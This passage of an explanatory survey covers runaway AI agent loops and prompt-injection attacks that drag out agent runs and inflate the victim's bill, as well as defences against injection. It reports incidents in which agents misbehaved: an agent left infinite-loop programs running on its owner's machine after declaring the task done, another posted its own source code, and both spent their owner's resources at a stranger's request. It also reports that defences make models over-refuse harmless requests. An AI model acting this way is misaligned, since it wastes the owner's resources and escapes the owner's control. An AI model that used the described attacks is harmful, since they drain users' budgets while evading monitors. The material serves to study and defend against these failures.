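Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 public Python repositories that use any of eight agent frameworks. They left out tutorials and the frameworks themselves. Two researchers reviewed the code for the 74 cases that remained after filtering and confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The other six were false alarms because their cycles, though real, had effective limits that were hard to trace, such as a default of three iterations inherited from a framework.

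| Pattern | Confirmed failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that restart the agent | 7 | 2 |
| Feedback from a runner, delegation or an evaluator | 5 | 4 |

The LiteRAG project contains a typical unlimited retry. Its planner asks the model for a plan in a set format. If the program cannot read the plan, it discards the error and asks again, and it also asks again if it reads the plan but rejects it. One retry is reasonable after a garbled answer, but a model that cannot produce the format will fail every time, and the program has no rule for stopping.

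One of the tool-call failures was in a virtual assistant that Nvidia publishes as a blueprint for other developers to build on. When the model returns an empty response, the program adds a message to the history asking for real output and calls the model again. The program doesn't limit these retries, so if the model keeps returning nothing, the history fills up with copies of the same request. Developers who use the blueprint could copy this flaw into their own products.

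In a conversation between agents, each agent's reply serves as the next agent's prompt, so every message leads to another. A developer can cap the number of turns or choose a phrase that ends the conversation, but only the cap works if the agents never produce the phrase.

Most of the 68 loops had some way to end. Hou and colleagues list a missing exit as a cause in only 23, but all 68 lacked a strong bound. In 26, the model's own output determined when the loop would stop, and the developers had apparently not planned for the model failing to finish.

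The 47 projects are 0.7% of those examined, but this is not an estimate of how common the fault is. Two other methods, a coding agent and direct questions to GPT-5.5, found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. The researchers tried those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found a possible cycle, so the number of missed failures in the other 6,285 is unknown. The filter also gave different results when they repeated the analysis, keeping 64 of the 68 confirmed failures on the second run and 60 on the third.

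The analyser excludes loops in which an agent makes no progress for reasons that the code can't show, such as the Pokémon agent's search for tea. An agent limited to a thousand steps could waste all of them this way without the analyser counting it as a failure.

Hou and colleagues show that these programs could run without limit, but not that any of them did. In some cases, a spending cap on the user's account or a time limit on the server might stop a loop that nothing in the code would stop.

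### Loops that users have reported

Bug reports are evidence that agents get stuck in ordinary use. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 3,037 reports about two programming agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. All the reports had attracted enough discussion to analyse. They found 255 bugs that occur only when the model responds in a particular way and the host handles that response badly.

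Users saw a retry loop in 33 of the 255 cases. Gemini-CLI accounted for 18 of these, Codex for 11, LangChain for three and CrewAI for one. The counts don't show which product loops most, because the products differ in how many people use them and how readily they file reports. They also don't show how many of the loops would have continued indefinitely. Silent errors, in which the agent produces a wrong result without any warning, were more than three times as common as retry loops.

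One report about Codex describes a delegation loop. A main agent created a sub-agent to do part of its work. The host gave the sub-agent a copy of the main agent's history and an instruction to treat the next message as its own task. The sub-agent's model did not follow this instruction and continued in the main agent's role, so it began creating sub-agents too. The copied history was accurate, but it described the main agent's job, so in the sub-agent's context it had much the same effect as a false goal.

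Loops like this can remain unfixed because people disagree about who is at fault. Chen and colleagues found that users often asked for a safeguard in the host, while developers sometimes blamed the model or were slow to respond to the proposed fix. In the Codex case, the model did make the mistake, but a host limit on how deeply agents could delegate would have contained it.

In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 Pro - Tool Call Looping Bug*, a developer wrote that an application using Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes called the same tool for hours, in some cases up to 37, even though the tool worked each time. The same prompt finished within seconds when the developer ran it again a few minutes later. In one day, the application made 83 calls to the model, which cost more than £400.

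That is almost £5 per call, so the expense came from a small number of very long calls. One of them lasted over 5,000 seconds. If the repetition happened within single calls, as a reply in the thread suggests, a limit of a hundred calls a day would not have prevented the bill, but a limit on time or tokens might have. Nobody in the thread confirmed the cause or checked the developer's code.

A second developer in the thread reported a similar problem with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, in almost 70% of interactions since 4 November 2025. After a shopping-cart tool had added a product, the model called it again to add the same product. The developer made the tool return an error saying that repeated calls were not allowed, but the model kept making them. A similar warning had little effect in the DeLoop tests. These are two users' accounts of models from 2025, so they show that such loops have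 occurred and can be expensive, but not how often they occur with current models.

### Agents left running in a laboratory

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes what happened when twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make a group of agents misbehave. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, with their own email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access to a virtual machine. The setup went against OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent directly. The study consists of individual cases, so it can show that a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

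One loop began when the researchers told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. The researchers had not specified when an email counted as dealt with. They first asked the agent to work out its own way of tracking replies, and eventually restricted it to unread messages. By default, OpenClaw also starts a new turn every 30 minutes so that the agent can look for work. Each turn may end normally and the next may repeat the same mistake, so limiting the steps within a turn would not stop such a loop.

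In a second incident, two agents, Ash and Flux, kept answering each other because a user was prompting them every few messages to continue. Their owner mistook the exchange for a runaway loop, panicked, and shut Flux down. The user's involvement was discovered only later. The researchers then tried four ways of producing a real loop.

In the first attempt, someone other than the owner asked the agent, Ash, to keep checking for recently changed files until nothing had changed. Ash checked at growing intervals for about three minutes, then stopped. The request included a clear stopping condition, and Ash applied it sensibly.

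In another attempt, the researchers had Ash contact Flux to compare notes on their projects. Flux saw its own earlier messages in the chat, took them for messages from a second copy of itself, and started posting its source code so that the supposed copy could compare. Ash correctly explained the mistake but did nothing about it. Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes and ended the conversation. Flux had misread the label on its own output when that output returned to its context, and the resulting false belief kept the exchange going.

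The longest exchange began when a researcher told both agents to respond to each other's messages with their thoughts and a further question, so every message called for another. The agents talked for about an hour and designed a system for coordinating their work. The exchange ended only because they chose to shut down the scheduled jobs that kept it going. Shapira and colleagues originally reported that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, but their corrected account no longer includes those figures. In the corrected account, the two agents still used their owner's resources at a stranger's request.

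The remaining attempt left two programs running after the agent had finished. A researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and monitor that file for changes, so that every check would cause a change. Ash avoided getting caught in this cycle by writing two small programs that ran as infinite loops, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete.

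Ash had given its final reply, so by the usual test it had stopped. A limit on its turns or tokens would not have stopped the two programs, because they ran on the owner's machine without the model. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files instead of one, Ash listed problems including wasted resources and processes that would be hard to shut down later. It left both programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

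## How can outside content prolong a loop, and what does that cost?

The runaway loops described so far mostly began by accident. An attacker can also cause one, because an agent usually decides for itself whether it has finished, based on a context that may contain text from outsiders. Suppose the scheduling agent has found that Thursday at ten suits both Dana and the user. If a tool result falsely indicates that part of the calendar is still unread, the agent may make another call instead of replying. Each new result can repeat the false indication, and the run continues until the model disregards it or the host intervenes.

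*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this termination poisoning. It is a form of indirect prompt injection, but the attacker doesn't need the agent to leak data or do anything forbidden. Every call can be one the user would have allowed. The harm is the bill for the extra work, or a task that fails because its budget ran out. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks that run up the victim's bill "denial of wallet", a term from cloud computing. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists them under *Agentic Resource Consumption* (AML.T0034.002), which covers expensive tool calls that use up a victim's budget and loops in which an agent keeps delegating work to itself.

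### Why long runs cost so much

The token counts for the Bisheng loop came from a simple sum. If the first call contains P tokens and every turn adds T more, the Nth call contains P + (N − 1)T, because the host resends the whole history each time. The input for all N calls is therefore

N·P + (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1))·T = N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, as in the Bisheng example, 10 calls process 65,000 input tokens and 50 calls process 1,325,000. Five times as many calls process about twenty times as many tokens. The formula assumes the host keeps the full history, and compressing it would slow the growth.

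A single long tool result also makes every later call longer. If an attacker adds X tokens of padding to the result that follows call k, a run of N calls processes X(N − k) extra tokens. Zhang, Xia and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.5 on a task that took four calls to the model. In one session they padded only the first tool result, by 400 tokens, and each of the next three calls was 404 to 407 tokens longer than in an ordinary session. In another they padded every result, and the excess grew from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. The agent completed the task each time, so its answer would not have alerted the user.

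Caching lowers the price of this repeated text but not the number of tokens. A provider can store its computation for the beginning of a prompt and charge less when a later prompt begins the same way. In the 50-call example, 1,274,000 of the 1,325,000 tokens are repeats and only 51,000 are new. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for repeats, the run would cost the same as 178,400 uncached tokens, and the 10-call run would cost the same as 16,400. The longer run would then cost about eleven times as much as the shorter one, instead of twenty. Cost would still grow faster than the number of calls, which is only five times higher.

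### Keeping an agent from finishing

Early work on this kind of attack measured failed tasks. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to make agents repeat an action until the host's step limit ended the run. They used 144 test cases in which a second language model simulated the tools. The attack raised the task failure rate from 15.3% to 59.4% for agents running on GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 9.1% to 32.1% for GPT-4, and from 10.5% to 88.1% for Claude 2.

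In those tests, the attack text came at the end of the user's instruction, which an outsider usually cannot edit. The researchers also built a working Gmail agent and hid attacks in its incoming email, but these attacks were less effective. The researchers did not measure what the extra steps cost, and they mostly relied on the agents' own reports of whether a task was complete.

*LoopTrap* tests whether outside text can delay the end of a task. Xu and colleagues ran eight models on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require AI assistants to take several steps and use tools. They simulated the tools so that a broken web page or a rate limit would not affect the number of steps. For each test, they divided the number of steps under attack by the number without the attack.

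The researchers first tried ten fixed kinds of text, with 3,000 runs per model. On average, the agents took 2.33 times as many steps as usual, ranging from 1.31 times for GLM-5 to 3.50 times for GPT-4o-mini. They then built a program that analyzed each model's behavior and wrote text tailored to the model and the task. This raised the average to 3.57 times, with a peak of 25 times. Gemini 3 Pro was one of the more resistant models against the fixed text, at 1.74 times, so a test with that text alone would have made it look fairly safe. The tailored text raised its average to 4.31 times, the highest of the eight models.

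Unlike an outside attacker, the program could see how the agent reacted and try again, in up to 20 rounds of three attempts for each task. An attacker could rehearse in the same way on a private copy of the agent, but would have to guess what the victim would ask.

Agents resisted better when they could check their own answers. One of the fixed texts made them take 3.58 times as many steps on technology questions but only 1.68 times as many on mathematics. A model can verify a calculation and stop, but a history question always leaves another source to consult. History questions were the most vulnerable overall. The pattern has exceptions, such as general-knowledge questions, on which agents also resisted fairly well. It still suggests that developers can make this attack harder by giving the agent a definite test of completion that the attacker cannot influence.

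### Tools that draw out a single request

An attacker who controls a tool can prolong a run without making the task fail. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered the text of tool servers so that a request that normally takes one call took several long ones. The server still returned the correct result at the end. They tested six open-weight models in a simulated agent, on 464 requests from two benchmarks.

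The largest increase was with Mistral Large, which normally wrote 87 tokens per request on one of the benchmarks and wrote 57,255 under attack, 658 times as many. This is a count of output tokens rather than money, although the paper describes it as an increase in cost per query. The smallest increase was 65.5 times, for Seed-32B. Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, more than Mistral Large, and its ratio was lower only because it also wrote much more without an attack.

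The agents completed the task through the long procedure in 76–96% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. A user who looked only at the answers would rarely have noticed anything wrong. Three kinds of monitor for unsafe or suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, presumably because nothing in them was unsafe in the usual sense. The attack also affected people who were not using the malicious tool, because other jobs on the same hardware ran at about half their normal speed.

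In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack in a real installation of OpenClaw. They delivered it through a skill, a set of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. This skill also came with a script. The table compares ordinary requests with requests under the strongest of three versions of the attack.

| Model | Input tokens, ordinary | Input tokens, attacked | Increase | Cost, ordinary | Cost, attacked |
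|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.40× | $0.02 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.87× | $0.01 | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.12× | $0.19 | $1.01 |

These increases are far smaller than those in the simulator, and the agents' tools help explain why. In the simulator, the models had to write out tens of thousands of tokens themselves, while in OpenClaw they had a command line, and some used it to write a short script that produced the long text. Gemini never wrote more than 1,273 tokens per request, so nearly all of its extra cost came from receiving its own history again. DeepSeek started using scripts early, and strengthening the attack barely changed its token use. The two studies used different models, so the tools may not explain the whole difference.

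Claude's run under the strongest attack was the most expensive and the least useful. It filled the context window, the host compressed the history, and the agent did not return the expected result. An attack meant only to waste money can therefore also make the task fail.

Under the strongest attack, 91% to 95% of the input came from the cache. The costs in the table are calculated at full price, without the discount for cached input, so Dong and colleagues treat them as upper bounds.

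*SkillBloat* (2026) also examines malicious skills, but for coding agents. Its attack multiplied token use by 5.42 to 10.15 on average, depending on the agent and model, and by 75.86 at most. These averages include only the best attack result for each task, so a typical attempt would probably do less damage. On one extremely simple task, the cost of using GPT-5.5 rose from $0.21 to $5.41.

### What one session can cost

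Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured what happens when an attacker takes over a service that the agent already uses. In most of their tests, the tool's name and description stayed the same and only its results changed. A list of approved tools would not stop such an attack, since the tool is on the list. They recorded 243 runs on six families of models, including ordinary runs for comparison, and calculated the total input of each run divided by the input of its first call:

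(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁

The highest value was 14,293, for a run on Mistral Large. This does not mean the attack made the run that many times as expensive, because any run with several calls scores well above 1. In five of the six families, the ordinary runs had medians between 24 and 55. The ratio also depends heavily on the length of the first call. In the 50-call example, it would be about 663 with the 2,000-token starting prompt and 6,175 with a 200-token one, even though the run with the shorter prompt would process slightly fewer tokens in total.

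Among the 69 attack sessions for which the researchers had list prices, the average cost was $0.82 and the highest was $3.404. None of the nine ordinary sessions cost more than $0.025. The loss per attack session is small, but a compromised service may have many users, and a thousand such sessions a day at the average cost would come to $820. The researchers ran their tests under turn and budget limits, so an attack could cost more than the $3.404 they observed.

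Most of the cost came from keeping the agent running. In a separate test where every session had four turns, the most expensive of three attacks raised the cost of a session by 25% with one provider and 31% with another. One of the three added almost nothing. The large ratios therefore require many turns, and agents differ greatly in how long they continue. With one version of the attack, most of the 11 runs on Llama 3.3 70B ended after the first call, but another run reached a ratio of 2,437.

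On tasks where the tool kept repeating the facts the agent needed, sessions cost 21–36% more when the host kept every result in full than when it deleted or summarised earlier ones.

### When a customer is the attacker

Companies that sell business software often charge a fixed subscription and pay for their agents' model calls themselves, so a customer can run up the company's costs. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who can write requests and supply a tool. The tool truthfully reports whether some background process has finished, and the customer asks the agent to confirm that it has before stopping. If other activity keeps the process busy, the agent keeps checking after it has completed the real task.

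The tool gives the agent no false information here. Like the Pokémon agent looking for tea, the agent takes steps that make sense for a goal it may be unable to reach. The tool and the request are also each harmless alone. In one test, an agent that had the tool but received an ordinary request made four calls and never used the tool. A company that reviews tools and requests separately could therefore approve both.

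One task was to create a chat channel and post a message. Qwen3.8-27B made 40 calls, ten times the usual number, when limited to 40 turns, and 200 calls, 40 times the usual number, when limited to 200 iterations. The ratio therefore mainly reflected the researchers' chosen limit. When the background updates stopped after ten changes, the agent finished normally after 37 calls. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped after 26 calls on the same task, without reaching the limit.

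Yu and colleagues also reran the *LoopTrap* attack on these two newer models, with a limit of 40 turns. The attack produced 2 to 10 times as many calls as usual with Qwen3.8-27B and 2.5 to 4 times as many with Claude Sonnet 5. They used only two tasks, but the result shows that the attack is not limited to the older models in the original study.

### Why these ratios cannot be ranked

The six studies that report ratios count different things and divide by different baselines.

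| Study | Setting | What the ratio compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Simulated tools | Steps with and without the attack | 3.57 on average, 25 at most |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulated agent | Output tokens with and without the attack | 65.5 to 658 |
| Dong and colleagues | Real OpenClaw installation | Input tokens under attack and in an ordinary request | 2.74 to 16.40 |
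| *SkillBloat* | Coding agents | Tokens with and without the attack | 75.86 at most |
| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | Paid model services, simulated tools | Input of the whole run and of its first call | 14,293 at most |
| Yu and colleagues | Business and other tasks, simulated background activity | Calls, requests or time with and without the attack | 93.88 at most |

An attack with a higher ratio in this table is not necessarily more expensive. The $5.41 session in *SkillBloat* cost about 26 times the usual amount, while the study with the ratio of 14,293 recorded no session above $3.404. Even within one study, the choice of baseline can change the ratio. For Gemini, Dong and colleagues report a 16.40-fold increase over a typical request, but an 8.89-fold increase in a run compared with its own matched baseline. Dollar costs avoid some of these problems, but they depend on the model's price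 and on whether the calculation includes the discount for cached text.

Many of the models are also out of date. *Breaking Agents* tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are several generations old. The main measurements by Zhang, Xia and colleagues include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and *LoopTrap* tested both GPT-4o and newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may be harder or easier to keep running, so the old results are a poor guide to how often an attack would work now. They are more useful for estimating the cost of a successful attack, because the input grows in the same way for any model whose host keeps resending the history.

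The researchers staged all of these attacks, and none of the studies measures how common they are. Zhang, Xia and colleagues decline to estimate how often the attacks occur or to say why anyone would carry them out. Attackers may have less motive than they do for stealing data, since they usually gain nothing directly from a stranger's larger bill. Victims would have trouble reporting such attacks accurately, because a badly written tool or a hard task can also produce a correct answer with an unexpectedly high bill.

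## Can a model learn to ignore instructions in the data it reads?

Attacks that steal data and attacks that only run up a bill both begin when a model acts on text an outsider wrote. The least disruptive remedy is to stop the model from doing so, because the agent keeps its tools, permissions and loop. The developer can mark outside text so the model recognises it, train the model to disregard instructions in it, or have a second model screen it first. The best models of 2026 ignore nearly all the attacks in older tests, but a strong attacker with enough attempts still gets through.

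### Marking untrusted text

The host knows which text came from a tool, but the model receives everything as one stream and can lose track of where each part came from. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposes altering outside text so that it looks different from the rest of the context. The developer's instructions explain the alteration and tell the model not to obey anything written that way. This method, called spotlighting, requires no training.

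The Microsoft researchers tried three versions. Delimiting puts a marker at each end of the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the text is marked throughout. Encoding rewrites the whole text in a code such as base64, which the model must decode as it reads.

The tests used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a simple planted instruction to reply with one keyword. GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the instruction in more than half of the documents, and a plain warning in the developer's instructions barely lowered that rate. In a summarising task, delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding to zero.

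Datamarking did not reduce GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced them badly because the model made decoding mistakes, although GPT-4 could mostly handle encoded text. Hines and colleagues therefore recommended encoding only for the most capable models. They advised against delimiters because an attacker who knows them can imitate them.

Google later applied spotlighting to emails by inserting a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that the method works mainly by breaking up the wording of the attack, which makes the model less likely to react to it. If so, the model has not really learned whose text it is reading, and the protection depends on how the attack is worded.

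### Ranking instructions by source

A developer can also train the model to make this distinction. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize the developer's instructions, then the user's, then any in tool results. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is aligned, meaning that it serves the same goals as the higher-ranked ones. Otherwise the instruction is misaligned, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot proceed.

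The OpenAI researchers generated training examples of both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned ones, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They trained another model to plant instructions in search results for these examples.

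Robustness improved by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack withheld from the training data, including injections through tools other than web browsing. After training, the model followed legitimate instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but it refused more often on two tests of harmless requests that resemble attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

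In a later OpenAI study, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, put the ranking into a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th source, in the order system, developer, user, tool. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows each source as long as some response would also satisfy everyone ranked above it. Taken literally, this rule allows some attacks. The agent could find a time to meet Dana and also grant the stranger's request for copies of the user's messages, so the rule blocks that request only if the developer or the user has already forbidden such things. Wallace and colleagues avoided this gap by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned, but a model that follows their policy strictly will also ignore installation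 instructions that a user has asked it to follow.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good responses. Each task, such as keeping a PIN secret, was easy apart from the conflicting instructions, and a short program could grade it. An attacking model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them against GPT-5-Mini as it trained. Average robustness over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. On OpenAI's internal set of prompt injections against agents, robustness rose from 44% to 100%.

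The training made the model worse at ordinary conversation. GPT-5-Mini's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. To keep the model from learning to refuse whenever it saw a password, the researchers included harmless requests that look forbidden and counted refusal as failure. Without those requests, robustness was slightly higher (95.7%), but a helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

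### Training on pairs of answers

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, trained models to prefer answers that carry out the original instruction over answers that carry out one added to the data. They started from a public collection in which a typical item has an instruction, some data to apply it to, and a good response. To simulate an attack, they added the instruction from a different item to the data. The collection already contains a response to both instructions, so nobody has to label anything. DeLoop uses the same loss to favour a recovery over a repeated call.

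An earlier defence, StruQ, trained models only to give the good answer. This does little to suppress any other response, because a model with a vocabulary of V tokens can write Vᴸ different responses of length L. The strongest automated attacks, which used full access to the model's internals, succeeded against StruQ 27% of the time on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 45% of the time on Llama3-8B-Instruct. SecAlign reduced these rates to 1% and 8%, with no loss on a test of general helpfulness.

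That last result did not hold for agents. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, applied SecAlign to the larger Llama 3.3 70B. The share of AgentDojo's user tasks that the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. No attacks succeeded, but an agent that completes so few tasks would also struggle to carry out an attacker's instructions.

SecAlign always put the simulated attack at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. At the start of an AgentDojo task, the last instruction is the user's request, and the model could respond to it with an empty message. Its successor, Meta-SecAlign, puts about half of the simulated attacks at the beginning of the data. This change alone raised the share of completed tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. Meta-SecAlign also uses answers that the model itself wrote before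 the training, so that the training doesn't push it towards another model's style.

With both changes, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in 1.9% of cases, down from 14.7%. The model also completed more tasks than it had before any defence, because it no longer failed to make usable tool calls or repeatedly restarted them. The researchers could not explain this improvement, and it did not carry over to other models. After the training, Qwen3.6-27B's task completion rate fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, and its attack success rate fell from 26.7% to 2.2%. On a separate test without tools, an attack that used the internals of the 70B model still succeeded 47.1% of the time.

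### Screening with a separate classifier

A classifier is a small model that reads each tool result and flags any that seem to contain an attack. Developers train it on examples of attacks and harmless text. They can add it without changing the agent's main model, but its mistakes can stop legitimate work.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested existing classifiers on harmless tool results. ProtectAI v2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the results in AgentDojo. Its false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the AgentDojo tasks, and PIGuard's would have stopped 59.8%. A typical false alarm was a routine password confirmation. Two other classifiers, Wolf Defender and one from Horizon-Labs, flagged under 1% of the results. A low rate of false alarms is useful only if the classifier also catches attacks.

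Many false alarms come from shortcuts that classifiers learn in training. If a word is common in attacks and rare elsewhere, a classifier may learn to flag it wherever it occurs. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced a test for this, using harmless sentences that contain such words. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports similar shortcuts in models trained to resist injection, which rejected harmless text because of its position, its topic or certain words in it.

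Even a fairly accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare, a problem that *PIDS-Bench* (2026) discusses. Suppose one tool result in 10,000 contains an attack, and the classifier catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless results. In a million results it will catch 90 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. An agent also reads many results in one task. With 18 results, and assuming independent errors, a 1% false-alarm rate would interrupt

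1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17%

of harmless tasks.

Attacks are also becoming harder to tell from ordinary text. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

Most of these results come from running a defended model against a fixed list of attacks and measuring the average success rate. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the relevant number is the highest success rate of any attack they could write. A defence can bring the average close to zero and leave the maximum close to one. Developers can also see the list while they design the defence, so they may unintentionally fit the defence to those attacks.

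*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to twelve published defences, including spotlighting and Meta-SecAlign. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

*AutoDojo* (2026) is an attempt to reduce the resources needed for adaptive tests so that they can be used routinely. Some defences remained effective in its tests, especially those that rely on the system's design rather than on the model.

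A failed adaptive attack is hard to interpret because the attacker may have been weak. *RAISED* (2026), which introduces a new training defence, reports that an existing adaptive attack made no progress against most of the models tested. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks.

OpenAI tested its training of GPT-5-Mini with both a fixed set of injections and human attackers. The trained model had a perfect score on the fixed set. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack it, with bonuses for success, and let them revise their attempts. The attackers succeeded in 11.7% of tasks, down from 36.2% before the training. Their tasks tested how the model ranks instructions in general, rather than injections into agents, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they show that the training helped and that the model is still vulnerable.

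### What developers and outside testers reported in 2026

OpenAI built an attacking model, GPT-Red, by training it against a collection of defending models so that both sides improved, and then used it to help train GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often on its hardest test of direct injections as its best model from four months earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. A developer that relied on the human testers would have greatly underestimated the risk of a successful attack. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's paper on the system, notes that the model has had less training on attacks that use images or other media, or that unfold over several turns.

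Safeguards around Anthropic's models have made attacks much less successful. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports browser-agent figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card. With extended reasoning and no safeguards, 50.7% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%.

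Gray Swan's public competition was an adaptive test, because people wrote attacks and saw how the models reacted. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and gave the participating developers the full attack data for their own models. The benchmark is a fixed test for any later model. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for fewer than 1% of the competition's attacks.

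Google DeepMind's own researchers showed that little can be concluded from that figure. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker that adapted to each model and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to trigger a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task. To pass, a model therefore had to disregard the instruction because of where it came from, rather than because the action was dangerous. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences.

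| Model under attack | Resisted a weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Resisted the strongest attacker, 150 attempts | Resisted the strongest attacker, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

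The weaker attacker ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash and the strongest on Gemini 4 Argon. Testing with only the weaker one would have made Argon look perfectly secure. Argon resists attacks much better than its predecessors, so training can help a lot. But attackers' models improve too, so a defence that works this year may fail next year. The open-weight models, which developers can run without any provider's safeguards, had almost no resistance.

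### Why a 1% success rate still matters

By the formula for repeated attempts given earlier, an independent 1% chance of success per email becomes, over a hundred emails,

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Even when attackers do get in, usually only a small share of their attempts succeed. In LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest in which people attacked a defended email assistant, 0.814% of submissions in the first phase and 0.337% in the second fully succeeded, according to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026).

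Real attempts are not independent, because they share a target. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak one and failed in the rest. The share of scenarios breached is therefore about 10%, not the 63% expected if attempts were independent. The figures from Guo and colleagues fit this pattern. Attackers succeeded in 0.4% of attempts on the trained model and made about 52 attempts per task. If those attempts were independent, attackers would have succeeded in roughly 19% of tasks, but they succeeded in 11.7%.

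An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success may rise over time. An attack that works on one user's agent may also work on everyone else's, since they run the same model.

### What a lower success rate is worth

A defence can be useful without being perfect. If an attempt costs the attacker c, succeeds with probability p and brings in G when it succeeds, the expected profit per attempt is

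pG − c

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time (p), a success earns $50 (G) and each attempt costs $0.10 (c), the attacker makes 40 cents per attempt on average. If training reduces p to 0.1%, the attacker loses 5 cents per attempt on average. The attacker also needs about 1,000 attempts per success instead of about 100, which gives the defender more chances to notice. Nasr and colleagues broke every classifier they tested but still consider classifiers useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

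Imperfect defences can also work better together. When Guo and colleagues added a second model to check the trained model's responses, human attackers succeeded in 7.1% of tasks instead of 11.7%. But on fixed tests, some of the other measures they added made the trained model less robust and less capable.

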